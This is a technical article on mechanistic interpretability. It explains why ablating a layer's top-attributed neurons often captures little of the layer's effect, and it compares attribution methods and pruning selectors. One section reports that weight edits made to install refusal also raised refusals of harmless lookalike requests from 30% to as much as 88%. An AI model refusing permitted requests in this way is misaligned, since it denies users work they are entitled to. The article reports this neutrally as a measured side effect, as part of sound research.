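# Why removing the top-attributed neurons can miss most of a distributed computation

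## The gap between a layer's effect and its top neurons' effect

Mechanistic interpretability studies how the internal parts of a trained neural network produce its behaviour. Much of this work tries to find the parts responsible for a particular behaviour, such as picking the verb form that agrees with a subject. Researchers often start by disabling a whole layer and find that this badly impairs the behaviour. They then score the layer's thousands of neurons by their estimated contribution to the behaviour, disable the handful with the highest scores, and measure again. This often impairs the behaviour far less than disabling the whole layer did.

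Removing a handful of top-attributed neurons can affect a behaviour more than removing randomly chosen neurons, yet leave most of the behaviour intact. A researcher could be wrong to conclude from this either that the handful is the mechanism or that it can be dismissed. Explaining why requires exact definitions of the parts, the interventions and the measures.

### Layers, neurons and logits

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a vector of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. This running vector is the residual stream. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token's vector separately. Heads and MLPs add their outputs to the stream. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026),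 in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the stream after layer i as

r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

where a(i) is the output of the attention heads and m(i) the output of the MLP. A component is a unit of this size: one head, or one whole MLP layer.

The MLP first expands the vector to a much greater length and applies a nonlinear function to it. A matrix called the output projection then shrinks the result back to the width of the stream. A neuron is one coordinate of the expanded vector, after the nonlinearity and before the output projection. The small reasoning model that Mishra (2026) examined most closely at this level, in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, has 8,960 neurons in each layer and 250,880 in all. Other papers use the word more broadly. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani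 and Dalvi, 2021) applies it to a single dimension of any component's output, and *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) does the same for the outputs of layers and their parts. Different studies may therefore be counting different things when they report numbers of "important neurons".

Each neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by the neuron's activation, to the residual stream. Neurons in the same MLP layer take no input from one another, so the layer's output is the sum of their contributions (plus, in some models, a constant). It is therefore reasonable to try to divide a layer's effect among its neurons. But later layers apply nonlinear operations to that output, so the neurons' individual effects on the final answer need not add up to the layer's effect.

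After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into one score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A token whose logit is d higher than another's is e^d times as probable. The most common output measure is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus that of a chosen wrong answer, such as "are" minus "is" after "The parents". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer it to probability because components contribute to it roughly linearly. The same gain of 2 logits can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

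### Ablation and patching

To test whether a part of a model matters, a researcher replaces its activation while the model runs and observes how the output changes. In ablation, the replacement is meant to remove the part's information about the current input. Zero ablation replaces the activation with zero, mean ablation with its average over a dataset, and resample ablation with its value on a random, unrelated input.

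Patching replaces an activation with its value from another chosen input. The researcher uses a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt, which differs in some respect and leads to another answer. Copying activations from the corrupted run into the clean run shows which parts of the model are necessary for the behaviour, while the reverse shows which parts are enough to restore it. Either way, the experiment detects only parts that respond to the difference between the prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of replacing Angela Merkel with Joe Biden in a sentence about which country a person leads. Patching will find the parts that process the leader's identity but miss those that determine that the answer should be a country.

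### The measures

Let m be the output measure, L a component and S a candidate set, the small group of neurons in L that a study proposes as carriers of the behaviour. Studies usually form S by top-k selection: they give every neuron an attribution score, a cheap estimate of its effect that commonly comes from gradients, and take the k neurons with the highest scores. Write Δ(X) for the fall in m when the researcher ablates X. Mueller and colleagues call this quantity the indirect effect of X, and the formula is the same for a layer, a neuron or a group. Then

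share explained = Δ(S) / Δ(L)

with the same kind of intervention above and below the line. Δ(L) is the component-level effect.

The mediated fraction answers a question about a pathway. Suppose a researcher changes something upstream, such as a word in the prompt, and the output measure moves by T. The researcher repeats the change while holding S at its original values, and the measure now moves by T_S. The part that has disappeared is

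mediated fraction = (T − T_S) / T

In a linear system, the drop in an effect when a mediator is held fixed equals the effect that passes through the mediator. Pearl (2014), in *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation*, writes the total effect as β + αγ, where β is the direct path and αγ is the path through the mediator. Holding the mediator fixed leaves β, so the difference is αγ. Pearl warns that the subtraction loses this meaning in nonlinear systems. Suppose an output equals x times z, and raising x from 0 to 1 also raises z from 0 to 1. The total effect is 1. With z held at 0, raising x does nothing, so the mediated fraction is 100%. But raising z alone, with x at 0, also does nothing. Similarly, holding a set of neurons fixed can remove all of an upstream effect even when changing those neurons alone would produce none of it.

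The result also depends on the value at which the mediator is held. Medical statistics has separate names for two choices. *Previous antiretroviral drug use compromises standard first-line HIV therapy* examines how far drug resistance accounts for the link between earlier treatment and later treatment failure. It calculates a "proportion mediated" from natural direct and indirect effects, and a "proportion eliminated" with resistance fixed at zero for every patient. Holding neurons at the values they had on each original prompt gives an analogue of the proportion mediated, while fixing them at a dataset average gives something closer to the proportion eliminated.

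Necessity and sufficiency describe the two directions of patching, each as a fraction of the gap between the clean and corrupted prompts:

necessity = [m(clean) − m(clean run with S ablated or corrupted)] / [m(clean) − m(corrupted)]

sufficiency = [m(corrupted run with S from the clean run) − m(corrupted)] / [m(clean) − m(corrupted)]

Corrupting a part can break a behaviour even if restoring that part alone would not bring it back, and the reverse can also happen. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with two parts, A and B, that feed a third. If the third part needs both (an AND gate), corrupting A alone breaks the behaviour, but restoring A alone after both are corrupted does not bring it back. If the third part needs only one of them (an OR gate), corrupting A alone has no effect because B still works, but restoring A alone after both are corrupted is enough to bring the behaviour back.

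Faithfulness and completeness come from the study of circuits, subnetworks that researchers propose as responsible for a task. Let m(∅) be the measure when every unit under study is ablated. Arora and colleagues use

faithfulness = [m(everything but S ablated) − m(∅)] / [m(intact) − m(∅)]

completeness = [m(S ablated) − m(∅)] / [m(intact) − m(∅)]

A perfect circuit has faithfulness 1 and completeness 0, so a lower completeness score is better. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) keeps an older and stricter definition of completeness, which requires the circuit and the full model to give similar outputs no matter which parts one knocks out of both.

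When the units studied are the neurons of a single layer and the rest of the model stays intact, completeness equals 1 minus the share explained. If the neurons' effects are also additive, faithfulness equals the share explained. So if a candidate set's faithfulness and share explained differ widely, the layer's neurons interact, meaning their joint effects differ from the sum of their individual effects.

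### A layer of 8,192 neurons

In a hypothetical layer where the neurons' effects add up, ablating all 8,192 neurons lowers the logit difference by 4.0. Ablating the 20 highest-scoring neurons lowers it by 0.02 each, or 0.4 in total. The other 8,172 account for the remaining 3.6, an average of 0.00044 each.

Ablating 20 neurons drawn at random from those 8,172 would reduce the logit difference by about 0.0088. Ablating the top 20 has roughly 45 times that effect, so a study could truthfully report that its neurons have a far larger effect than randomly chosen ones, even though they account for only a tenth of the layer's effect. Ablating the whole layer divides the odds of the right answer over the wrong one by about 55, while ablating the top 20 divides them by about 1.5. If the remaining neurons contributed equally, a researcher would have to ablate more than 3,600 of them along with the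 top 20 to reach half of the layer's effect.

These 20 neurons form a weak tail, meaning that their scores are far above the typical neuron's but together they contribute little of the layer's effect. The ranking doesn't show this because it compares neurons only with one another, not with the total. If the other 8,172 neurons together supplied only 0.04 logits, the top 20 would have the same scores and ranks but would explain 91% of the layer's effect.

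A random control, which applies the same intervention to equally many randomly chosen neurons, will not separate the two layers either. It tests whether a set has an unusually large effect but doesn't measure how much of the behaviour the set covers. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) reports a control of this type for attention heads in GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 heads. Five selected heads had a larger average effect on held-out data than random heads and than heads from matching layers. Each comparison used 1,000 random draws and gave p = 0.001, about the lowest value possible with that many draws. A set that covers 10% of a behaviour could reach this value as easily as one that covers 90%. Measuring coverage requires ablating the whole component and dividing the set's effect by the component's effect.

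Real contributions can also be negative. Suppose some neurons together added 5.0 logits and others subtracted 1.0, giving the same total of 4.0. If a researcher removes the neurons in order, starting with the largest positive contribution, the cumulative share rises to 125% and then falls to 100% as the negative neurons are included. The share first reaches 100% while some positive neurons and all the negative ones are still missing from the set. Heimersheim and Nanda describe this problem for attention heads that consistently lower performance. An analysis can seem to recover the full behaviour, or more, after finding half of the positive heads and none of the negative ones. They consider the problem unsolved. The sign of a contribution can also depend on the measure. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), ablating some neurons improved the logit difference but reduced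 accuracy. Where positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, Δ(L) is close to zero and the share explained can take almost any value.

### One neuron and the word "an"

A small set of neurons does sometimes match the effect of its whole layer. *We Found An Neuron in GPT-2*, a 2023 write-up of a winning hackathon entry, is about how GPT-2 Large chooses between "a" and "an" before producing the word that follows. The clean prompt described picking a pear from a pear tree and ended "I climbed up the apple tree and picked". The model gave "an" a probability of 64%. The corrupted prompt replaced "apple" with "lemon", and the model then preferred "a".

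The researchers first applied the logit lens, which converts the residual stream into logits after every layer as though the model ended there. The logit difference between "an" and "a" jumped after the MLP of layer 31. They then copied activations from the clean run into the corrupted run, one layer at a time, and calculated the fraction of the logit difference that this recovered, using the sufficiency formula above. The MLP of layer 31 recovered 49%. When they repeated the procedure for single neurons in that layer, neuron 892 alone recovered 50%.

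On this measure the neuron accounts for about 102% of the layer's effect, and the post calls the rest of the layer "entirely unhelpful". That is a fair description of the other neurons' net effect, which is about minus one percentage point, but they could all be doing nothing or making sizeable contributions that cancel. The figure comes from one pair of prompts and measures only sufficiency. Testing necessity would require the opposite patch, from the lemon prompt into the apple prompt. The figure also doesn't show that the neuron is the whole mechanism. The neuron receives the results of thirty-one earlier layers (the numbering starts at 0), so restoring its clean value brings in whatever those layers had computed about apples.

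The post's logit-lens graph shows logits, while its patching graphs show recovered fractions, so their values can't be compared directly. The investigators explained this to a reader who had put the layer's direct contribution to the logit difference at about 1.5 and the neuron's at about 0.4, and had asked where the other 1.1 came from. The reader appears to have mistaken the 0.4, a fraction, for logits. If so, dividing it by 1.5 to get 27% does not give the neuron's share of the layer's contribution. Calculating that share would require multiplying the neuron's activation on the clean prompt by the amount by which its output weights favour "an" over "a".

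The reply leaves a discrepancy about the layer. By the logit lens, layer 31 seemed to account for the whole effect, yet patching it recovered only half. The investigators were unsure why, but suggested that a later MLP adds to the logit for "a" in the lemon run, and that the patch hardly changes this contribution. The methods also measure different things. The logit lens measures everything the layer writes in favour of "an" on the clean prompt, while patching measures only what depends on apple versus lemon, after later layers have responded.

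The measured effect of a single neuron also depends on the measure used. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) examines "entropy neurons", which have little direct influence on any particular token and act mainly by changing the scale of the residual stream at the final normalisation step. The study mean-ablated each neuron twice, once normally to measure its total effect on the model's loss, and once with that scale frozen to measure its direct effect. The two effects did not differ significantly for randomly selected neurons, but for some entropy neurons the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total. Ranking neurons by direct contribution would therefore have missed them.

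### Why the share can be small

At least five different situations can leave a candidate set with a small share explained, and several may hold in one layer.

The simplest explanation is that the layer, like the invented one, works through many small contributions. The top k neurons' share of the layer's effect then rises slowly as k grows, however the neurons are ranked. Mishra's measurements suggest how small these contributions can be. He ablated MLP neurons and recorded the rise in the model's loss on the tokens of its own reasoning. The median effect of a single neuron was 2.4 × 10⁻⁵, below the measurement floor of 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ that he estimated from a perturbation no larger than rounding error. Rankings of single neurons from two halves of the data hardly agreed (a rank correlation of 0.059), whereas rankings of groups of about 100 agreed well (0.781). Mishra also ablated 50 groups of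 100 neurons and compared each group's effect with the sum of its members' single effects. Ablating the whole group raised the loss for 90% of the groups, but the sum was negative for all of them, which he attributes to cancellation. The sums are weaker evidence than the group effects, because a slight numerical bias repeated over 100 readings below the floor could also make a sum negative.

Poor selection produces the same low number when the score misses a better set of the same size. A layer of 8,192 neurons contains roughly 10⁶⁰ different sets of 20, too many to check, and Sajjad and colleagues note that finding the best group by ablation is NP-hard, so all practical methods approximate. Top-k selection is a severe approximation because it scores each neuron on its own and can't detect pairs that matter only jointly. If another ranking finds 20 neurons that account for a much larger share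 of the effect, the original selection was poor. If several unrelated rankings all find only a tenth, the effect is more likely to come from many small contributions, though the rankings may all be missing the same neurons.

Redundancy means that other units already do the same job, as in the OR gate, so removing a few has little effect and removing all of them has a large one. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) reports an extreme case in attention heads. At one point in a model's training, zeroing eight first-layer heads together lowered the output measure by 2.80. The drops from zeroing each head separately summed to 0.078, or 0.462 ignoring signs, so cancellation cannot explain the difference. In self-repair, a related effect, other parts change their contribution after the ablation. Heimersheim and Nanda, citing *The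 Hydra Effect* (2023), put the compensation at about 0.7 of what the ablated part had supplied, which leaves 0.3 visible. Because neurons in the same layer take no input from each other, the repair of an ablated neuron must come from later layers. Self-repair lowers the share of the layer's effect that the top neurons explain only if later layers compensate better for losing a few neurons than for losing the whole layer.

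The neuron may also be the wrong unit. Mueller and colleagues point out that the features a network uses need not line up with its neurons. A feature can be a direction in activation space, which is a weighted combination of many neurons. If a behaviour depended on one direction spread evenly over 8,192 neurons, the top 20 neurons would hold 0.24% of it, but removing that direction would remove the whole effect. Counting neurons cannot distinguish this case from many small, separate contributions. Only a search over directions or other units can, and it needs extra machinery, such as a trained classifier or autoencoder, which can introduce its own errors.

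Finally, the measured effect of the whole layer may be too large. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson point out that ablation not only deletes information the model needed but can also "spoof" later layers, feeding them a value that points to a different input or conflicts with their other inputs. To reduce spoofing, they replaced each component's output with the constant that hurt the model least. When GPT-2 small had to identify the indirect object of a sentence, the loss that remained for the median component was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling and 33.0% of that under mean ablation. Most of the usual effect was therefore damage beyond the loss of information. Suppose the same held for the invented layer, so that only a third of its 4.0 logits reflected deleted information, and that ablating 20 neurons barely disturbed the later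 layers. The share explained would then rise from 10% to 30% without any change in the neurons. If ablating a layer harms unrelated tasks as much as the chosen one, there is reason to suspect this kind of damage.

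## How attribution ranks neurons, and a test of seven rankings

The share explained depends on how a researcher scores neurons, because the scores determine which ones enter the candidate set. The most direct score is the effect of ablating or patching each neuron on its own. Measuring it takes one forward pass (one run of the model) per neuron and prompt, which soon becomes too much computation. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neurons in the language model Chinchilla 70B on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, treating a neuron at each token position as a separate unit. Researchers therefore usually use gradients to estimate every neuron's effect at once.

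### Activation times gradient, and attribution patching

The gradient of the output measure m with respect to a neuron's activation h, written ∂m/∂h, is the rate at which m changes when h changes slightly. A backward pass, the same procedure that computes updates during training, gives this rate for every neuron in the model. Multiplying the rate by the size of a proposed change gives an estimate of the effect. If the change is to set the activation to zero, the estimated fall in m is

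activation × gradient = h · ∂m/∂h

This costs one forward and one backward pass for all neurons. Attribution patching replaces zero with h′, the neuron's activation on a corrupted prompt:

attribution patching = (h − h′) · ∂m/∂h

The gradient still comes from the clean prompt, and a second forward pass supplies h′. Both formulas assume that the slope of m stays the same as at the current activation. They are exact if m is linear in h, and otherwise tend to be less accurate for larger changes in h.

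Kramár and colleagues identified two common ways attribution patching misses an important unit. One is saturation, where an activation feeds into a flat region of a function. The gradient there is close to zero, even though a large enough change would leave that region and alter the output. They found this mainly in attention, where a head may already put nearly all its weight on one token.

The other problem is cancellation between a unit's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is +1.0 and the indirect effect is −0.9, so the true effect is 0.1. An estimate that overstates the indirect effect by 10% puts it at −0.99 and the total at 0.01, a tenth of the true value. To correct for this, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of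 the resulting estimates. For saturated attention, they recompute the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only after that step.

Attribution patching's errors can be large. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) compared its estimates with the effects measured by real patching on fourteen combinations of model and task, mainly for attention heads. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error ran from 7% to 69% of the range of true effects. One head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by attribution patching, so a researcher who kept the top 20 would have missed it.

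Zhang and Wang located the source of the error by adding the next term of the expansion. If δ is the change in activation and H the matrix of second derivatives of m, then

true change in m = ∂m/∂h · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + smaller terms

Most of the error came from the second term, which depends on how the rest of the network responds to the change. The error was almost uncorrelated (0.04) with the curvature of the unit's own activation function. Adding the second term to the estimate reduced the error by 56–67% for neurons measured before their nonlinearity, but by only 2–7% for neurons measured after it. Zhang and Wang say the smaller gain occurs because an activation's effect is nearly linear once the nonlinearity has acted. Kramár and colleagues measured neurons after the nonlinearity for the same reason.

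The correction takes two backward passes for each unit on each prompt, whereas patching the unit directly takes one forward pass and involves no approximation. Direct patching is therefore the better check for a short list of candidates. Kramár and colleagues rank neurons by attribution patching, then patch the top-ranked ones and discard those that turn out not to matter. This catches neurons with inflated scores but misses neurons whose scores are underestimated, because only the top-ranked ones are patched.

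To limit that risk, Kramár and colleagues patch random subsets of the remaining neurons and calculate an upper bound on the effect of any single neuron that the ranking has missed. This bound only loosely limits the neurons' combined effect. In the invented layer of 8,192 neurons, if each of the 8,172 outside the top 20 contributed at most 0.001 logits, together they could still contribute about 8 logits, twice the effect of the whole layer.

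### Integrated gradients and relevance patching

Integrated gradients address saturation by averaging the gradient along the path from h′ to h:

integrated gradients = (h − h′) · ∫₀¹ ∂m/∂h dα, with the gradient taken at h′ + α(h − h′)

A function that is flat at h may be steep elsewhere along the path to h, and the average includes the steep part. In practice, researchers replace the integral with an average over a few points, each of which needs its own forward and backward pass. Using too few points makes this estimate inaccurate. Arora and colleagues used ten, and they note that earlier work found the method noisy in deep models.

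The result also depends on which activations move along the path. Arora and colleagues' formula moves one neuron while holding the others fixed, whereas *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) moves all units together. If only one neuron moves, integrating the slope along the path gives the total change, so the exact integral equals the effect of patching that neuron alone, which one forward pass could have measured. Zhang and Wang estimate that running this single-unit version separately for every attention head takes about 25 GPU-days per task in models of 8 billion parameters or more.

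If an attribution method changes all of a layer's activations together, it can score every neuron in a few passes, and the scores add up to the effect of replacing all those activations. But each score then includes part of the neurons' joint effect, so it no longer estimates the effect of removing that neuron alone.

Relevance patching, or RelP, keeps to a single backward pass but alters what that pass computes. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, replace the gradient with a coefficient ρ:

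RelP = (h − h′) · ρ

To compute ρ, they freeze part of each nonlinear operation in the backward pass, treating that part as a constant fixed at its forward-pass value. The forward pass does not change. The frozen parts include the divisor in each normalisation step and the weights that attention heads place on earlier tokens.

The activation function SiLU illustrates the effect of freezing. It multiplies its input x by a gate between 0 and 1 that increases with x. At x = 1 the output is 0.73, so setting x to zero would lower the output by 0.73. The ordinary gradient there is 0.93, because raising x also raises the gate, so activation × gradient overstates the drop. With the gate frozen at 0.73, the gradient is also 0.73 and the estimate is exact.

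Where two signals multiply each other, a further rule halves the gradient. If the signals are 2 and 3, their product is 6, and activation × gradient gives each signal a score of 6, or 12 in total. Halving the gradient gives each a score of 3, for the correct total of 6. But removing either signal alone would remove all 6. Scores that add up to the whole effect can therefore fail to predict the effects of single ablations.

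RelP needs two forward passes and one backward pass, the same as attribution patching. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested it on 100 sentences in which a model had to name the person receiving an object. For the outputs of whole MLP layers in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with real patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. The improvement for attention outputs was smaller. RelP also requires the user to choose suitable rules for each model architecture. Arora and colleagues applied RelP to single neurons, and in their study of subject-verb agreement it did better than integrated gradients while using a tenth as many backward passes.

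Freezing introduces its own errors. A neuron that works by changing which tokens a later head attends to gets no credit for that effect, because the backward pass treats the attention weights as constants. The entropy neurons described earlier, which act mainly through the scale of the final normalisation step, would lose most of their score for a similar reason.

### What top-k selection assumes

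Top-k selection needs a single score for each neuron, so researchers must first combine each neuron's scores from many prompts. Arora and colleagues average the signed scores, while Kramár and colleagues average the absolute values. A neuron that raises m by 0.5 on half of the prompts and lowers it by 0.5 on the other half scores 0 under the first rule and 0.5 under the second.

Choosing the top k gives the best set of that size if two conditions hold. The scores must be accurate, and the effect of removing a set must equal the sum of its members' single effects:

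Δ(S) = Σ Δ(i), summed over the neurons i in S

Kramár and colleagues call the approximate form of this condition node additivity, and their bound on missed neurons also relies on it. It leaves out the interactions in Zhang and Wang's expansion, where patching neurons i and j together adds a term δᵢHᵢⱼδⱼ that appears in neither neuron's own score. A layer of 8,192 neurons has about 33.5 million such pairs, and effects can also depend on three or more neurons. *Matryoshka Attribution* points out that a full account of n interacting components requires 2ⁿ forward passes, which is over a million for 20 neurons.

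A small example shows how badly selection can go wrong when additivity fails. Let two neurons with activations a and b feed an output

y = min(1, a + b)

with a = b = 1. The sum is 2, but the output cannot exceed 1, so y = 1. Removing the first neuron leaves min(1, 0 + 1) = 1, and removing the second does the same. Each single effect is zero. The gradient is zero as well, because a small change to a sum of 2 leaves the output at its ceiling. Activation × gradient and attribution patching therefore score both neurons at zero. Zhang and Wang's correction adds nothing, since the curvature there is also zero.

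Integrating along one neuron alone gives zero too. As a rises from 0 to 1 with b fixed at 1, the sum goes from 1 to 2 and the output stays at 1 throughout. Now let both rise together from zero, so that a = b = α and y = min(1, 2α). The gradient with respect to a is 1 until α reaches 0.5 and 0 afterwards. Its average over the path is 0.5, so each neuron scores 0.5, and the scores add up to 1. That is indeed what removing both neurons costs, since y then falls from 1 to 0. (RelP has no rule for this function, but freezing the ratio of output to input, as it does for SiLU, would also give 0.5 each.)

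Suppose the output also receives 0.1 from each of two other neurons, c and d, making y = 1.2. A researcher who picks the top two neurons by single effect will choose c and d. Removing them lowers y by 0.2, or 17% of the total, while removing a and b would lower it by 1.0, or 83%. Patching each neuron to measure its effect directly would not correct the ranking, because the single effects of a and b really are zero.

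Joint integrated gradients would rank a and b first. They would also give 0.5 to a neuron that independently added 0.5 to the output, even though removing that neuron alone would lower y by 0.5 and removing a alone would not lower y at all. Only joint ablations can distinguish these cases. Some methods, including the one in *Matryoshka Attribution*, search directly for good sets of neurons instead of giving each neuron a single score.

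### Seven rankings on five models

*Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth et al., 2026) tested whether rankings identify the parts a model can and cannot do without. It ranked rows of weight matrices rather than activation neurons. Each row produces one output coordinate of an attention or MLP matrix, and zeroing the row sets that coordinate to zero. In the MLPs of the models tested, a neuron's activation is the product of two values, each computed from a row of a different matrix, so zeroing either row sets the activation to zero. A row of the output projection instead produces one coordinate of the layer's output, to which every neuron in the layer may contribute.

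Eswar and colleagues tested five models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 1 to 12 billion parameters. For each model, they pooled the rows from all layers into a single ranking. They then removed a given percentage of rows, starting with either the least relevant or the most relevant, and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text without retraining the model. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. If a ranking is good, perplexity should rise only a little when the least relevant rows are removed and a lot when the most relevant rows are removed.

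Eswar and colleagues compared seven ways of scoring rows, which they call selectors. Four use no gradients: random scores, the average size of a row's weights (magnitude), weight size multiplied by typical input size (Wanda), and the average size of the row's output (mean activation). The other three are layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which RelP borrows from; integrated gradients with 16 steps; and a consensus ranking that averages a row's ranks under the first two. They also measured rank stability, the correlation between a ranking based on 8 text samples and one based on 128. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B with 30% of its rows removed. The intact model has a perplexity of 10.6.

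| Selector | Rank stability | Perplexity without the lowest-ranked 30% | Perplexity without the highest-ranked 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | – | 762,286 | 645,432 |
| Magnitude | – | 1,050,000 | 2,030,000 |
| Wanda | 0.9998 | 360,083 | 976,078 |
| Mean activation | 0.994 | 139,874 | 930,749 |
| LRP | 0.913 | 830 | 8,320,000 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 97.8 | 1,400,000 |
| Consensus | 0.945 | 66.1 | 1,540,000 |

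Mean activation produces almost the same ranking from 8 samples as from 128, yet removing the rows it ranks lowest raises perplexity to 139,874 in the table. That is slightly worse than guessing uniformly among the model's tokens, which would give about 128,000. Removing the same number of rows chosen by integrated gradients gives 97.8. A stable ranking is therefore not evidence of a correct one. Instability isn't a good sign either, since LRP has the least stable ranking of the five, and removing its lowest-ranked rows does the most damage among the gradient-based selectors.

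The same divide appeared in all five models. With the lowest-ranked 30% removed, the three gradient-based selectors gave perplexities between 66 and 993, while the other four gave at least 48,000. Even the best result, from the consensus ranking, multiplied the perplexity of Llama-3.1-8B by six and lowered its average accuracy on eight question-answering and reasoning tasks from 67% to 39%. A ruined model scores about 30% on these tasks. The lowest-ranked rows mattered less than the others, but the model was still using many of them.

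The advantage also depends on the number of rows removed. In Gemma-3-12B, removing the 10% of rows ranked lowest by Wanda or mean activation left perplexity at its original 19.0, while using the three gradient-based selectors raised it to between 36 and 57. At 15% the order reversed, and using mean activation raised perplexity to 680.

The last column of the table does little to distinguish the selectors, because at 30% even random removal ruins the model. Removing 5% is more informative. Removing the highest-ranked 5% of rows from Llama-3.1-8B gave perplexities of 653,000 for integrated gradients, 611,000 for LRP and 715,000 for mean activation, compared with 101 for random rows. By this test, mean activation is as good as the gradient-based selectors at finding rows whose removal is disastrous. However, it also gives low ranks to rows that the model needs, which ablating only its top-ranked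 rows would not reveal.

The random selector's bottom 5% and top 5% are both random sets of rows, yet removing one gave a perplexity of 5,647 and removing the other gave 101. Two selectors could therefore differ by a factor of several tens at a single setting by chance. The gap between mean activation and integrated gradients at 30% is much larger, a factor of 1,430, and it recurs across models.

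One control shows how much of a ranking's success can come from how many rows it removes from each layer. Eswar and colleagues counted the rows that LRP and integrated gradients removed from each layer of Llama-3.1-8B, then removed the same number from each layer at random. With integrated gradients' layer counts, removing random rows raised perplexity to 1,301, compared with 97.8 for removing the rows the method ranked lowest, so the choice of rows within layers mattered. With LRP's layer counts, random rows gave 459, lower than the 830 for LRP's own rows. LRP's advantage over fully random removal in this model therefore seems to come from how it distributes rows across layers. If the random control had ignored layers, that advantage would have looked like a result of how LRP ranks individual rows.

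### Installing refusal by removing rows

Eswar and colleagues also tested whether a ranking can identify rows tied to one behaviour, refusing harmful requests, rather than to general language ability. They used four instruction-tuned models and matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts in five areas (hate, crime, adult content, medicine and law). They scored rows by their contribution to the choice between opening with refusal or compliance, contrasted the harmful prompts with the harmless ones, and lowered the scores of rows that mattered for ordinary text. They then zeroed the top-ranked rows and counted how often the model refused.

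Llama-3.1-8B originally refused from 2% of harmful prompts about law to 49% of those about hate. When the rows chosen by LRP, integrated gradients or the consensus ranking were zeroed, it refused 82–95% of harmful prompts about hate and crime. It refused at most 8% of the matched harmless prompts, and perplexity rose by only 2 to 4 points. Zeroing random rows or rows chosen by mean activation did not have this effect.

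To test whether the individual rows mattered, and not just their layers, Eswar and colleagues compared LRP's rows with the same number of random rows in each layer. LRP's rows gave a refusal rate of 81% for hate, against an average of 27% for the random rows. The rates were 93% against 26% for crime, and 77% against 0.3% for medicine.

The medical result is weaker evidence than it looks. Eswar and colleagues had to zero about 10% of rows to install refusal there, and the model's ability to solve school maths problems fell to zero. Zeroing the control rows may have done even more harm, because the procedure steered LRP away from rows needed for ordinary text but chose the random rows without that restriction. In the base version of the same model, zeroing a random 10% of all rows pushed perplexity above 22,000. A model that damaged can hardly produce coherent text, including a refusal. A fairer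 control would draw random rows only from those with equally little importance for ordinary text. The hate and crime results are less exposed to this problem because only 2% of rows were removed.

The edits also changed behaviour less selectively than the results on the matched prompts suggest. On a benchmark of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, the refusal rate rose from 30% to between 57% and 88%. The edits for hate and crime also lowered accuracy on the maths problems by 22 to 34 percentage points.

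LRP and integrated gradients both installed refusal, but with largely different rows. Of all the rows in the top 1% of either ranking, only 3–6% were in both. That overlap is about ten times what chance would produce, but far too small for the two sets to count as the same mechanism. Integrated gradients gave higher refusal rates in nine of ten comparisons on the two smallest Llama models, while on the two larger models the methods did equally well.

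Eswar and colleagues therefore claim only that the rows are sufficient, meaning that zeroing them is enough to produce refusal, and specific, meaning that zeroing random rows from the same layers does not produce it. "Sufficient" has a different meaning in patching. They do not claim that either set is necessary or unique, and they warn that anyone who treats a ranking's top rows as the mechanism would also need to show that those rows are necessary.

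## The first small-group claims, on gender bias and factual recall

Two earlier papers made stronger claims for small groups of neurons. A 2020 paper concluded that about 4% of a language model's neurons could reproduce its entire gender-bias effect, and a 2021 paper traced single facts to about four neurons each. Both scored neurons one at a time. Later researchers retested these claims, and one group replaced this scoring with a search for neurons that have a large effect together.

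### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, used prompts such as "The nurse said that", which they built from 17 templates and 169 professions. For each prompt they measured

y = p(anti-stereotypical pronoun) / p(stereotypical pronoun)

In their worked example, the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, so y was 0.14. They then replaced the profession with a word for the gender opposite to its stereotype, and changing "nurse" to "man" raised y to 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change, y(man) / y(nurse) − 1, which is about 93 here. The average total effect was 112.3 in GPT-2 small and 0.12 in a copy of the model with random weights.

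Vig and colleagues tested a set of neurons by leaving "nurse" in the prompt and copying in the values those neurons took when the prompt said "man", which is patching in the sufficiency direction. Their neurons are coordinates of the residual stream at the profession word, not MLP neurons. They come from every layer and from the word embedding, the vector that enters the first layer.

Vig and colleagues ranked the neurons by their individual effects and patched them starting from the highest-ranked, adding 96 at a time. In GPT-2 small, patching the top 4% matched the effect of patching every neuron. Most of the remaining neurons added little, and many reduced the effect.

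With 768 coordinates in the embedding and in each of 12 layers, the model has 9,984 of these neurons, so 4% is about 400. That is a small fraction of the model, but it equals more than half the coordinates of a single layer. Patching all 768 coordinates of the profession's embedding must reproduce the whole effect in any such model, because it turns "nurse" into "man" and the rest of the computation follows. Of the neurons in the top 4%, 57% came from the embedding and the first layer. The result therefore shows that about half as many coordinates as the word's full embedding has are enough, which is much weaker concentration than "4% of the model" suggests.

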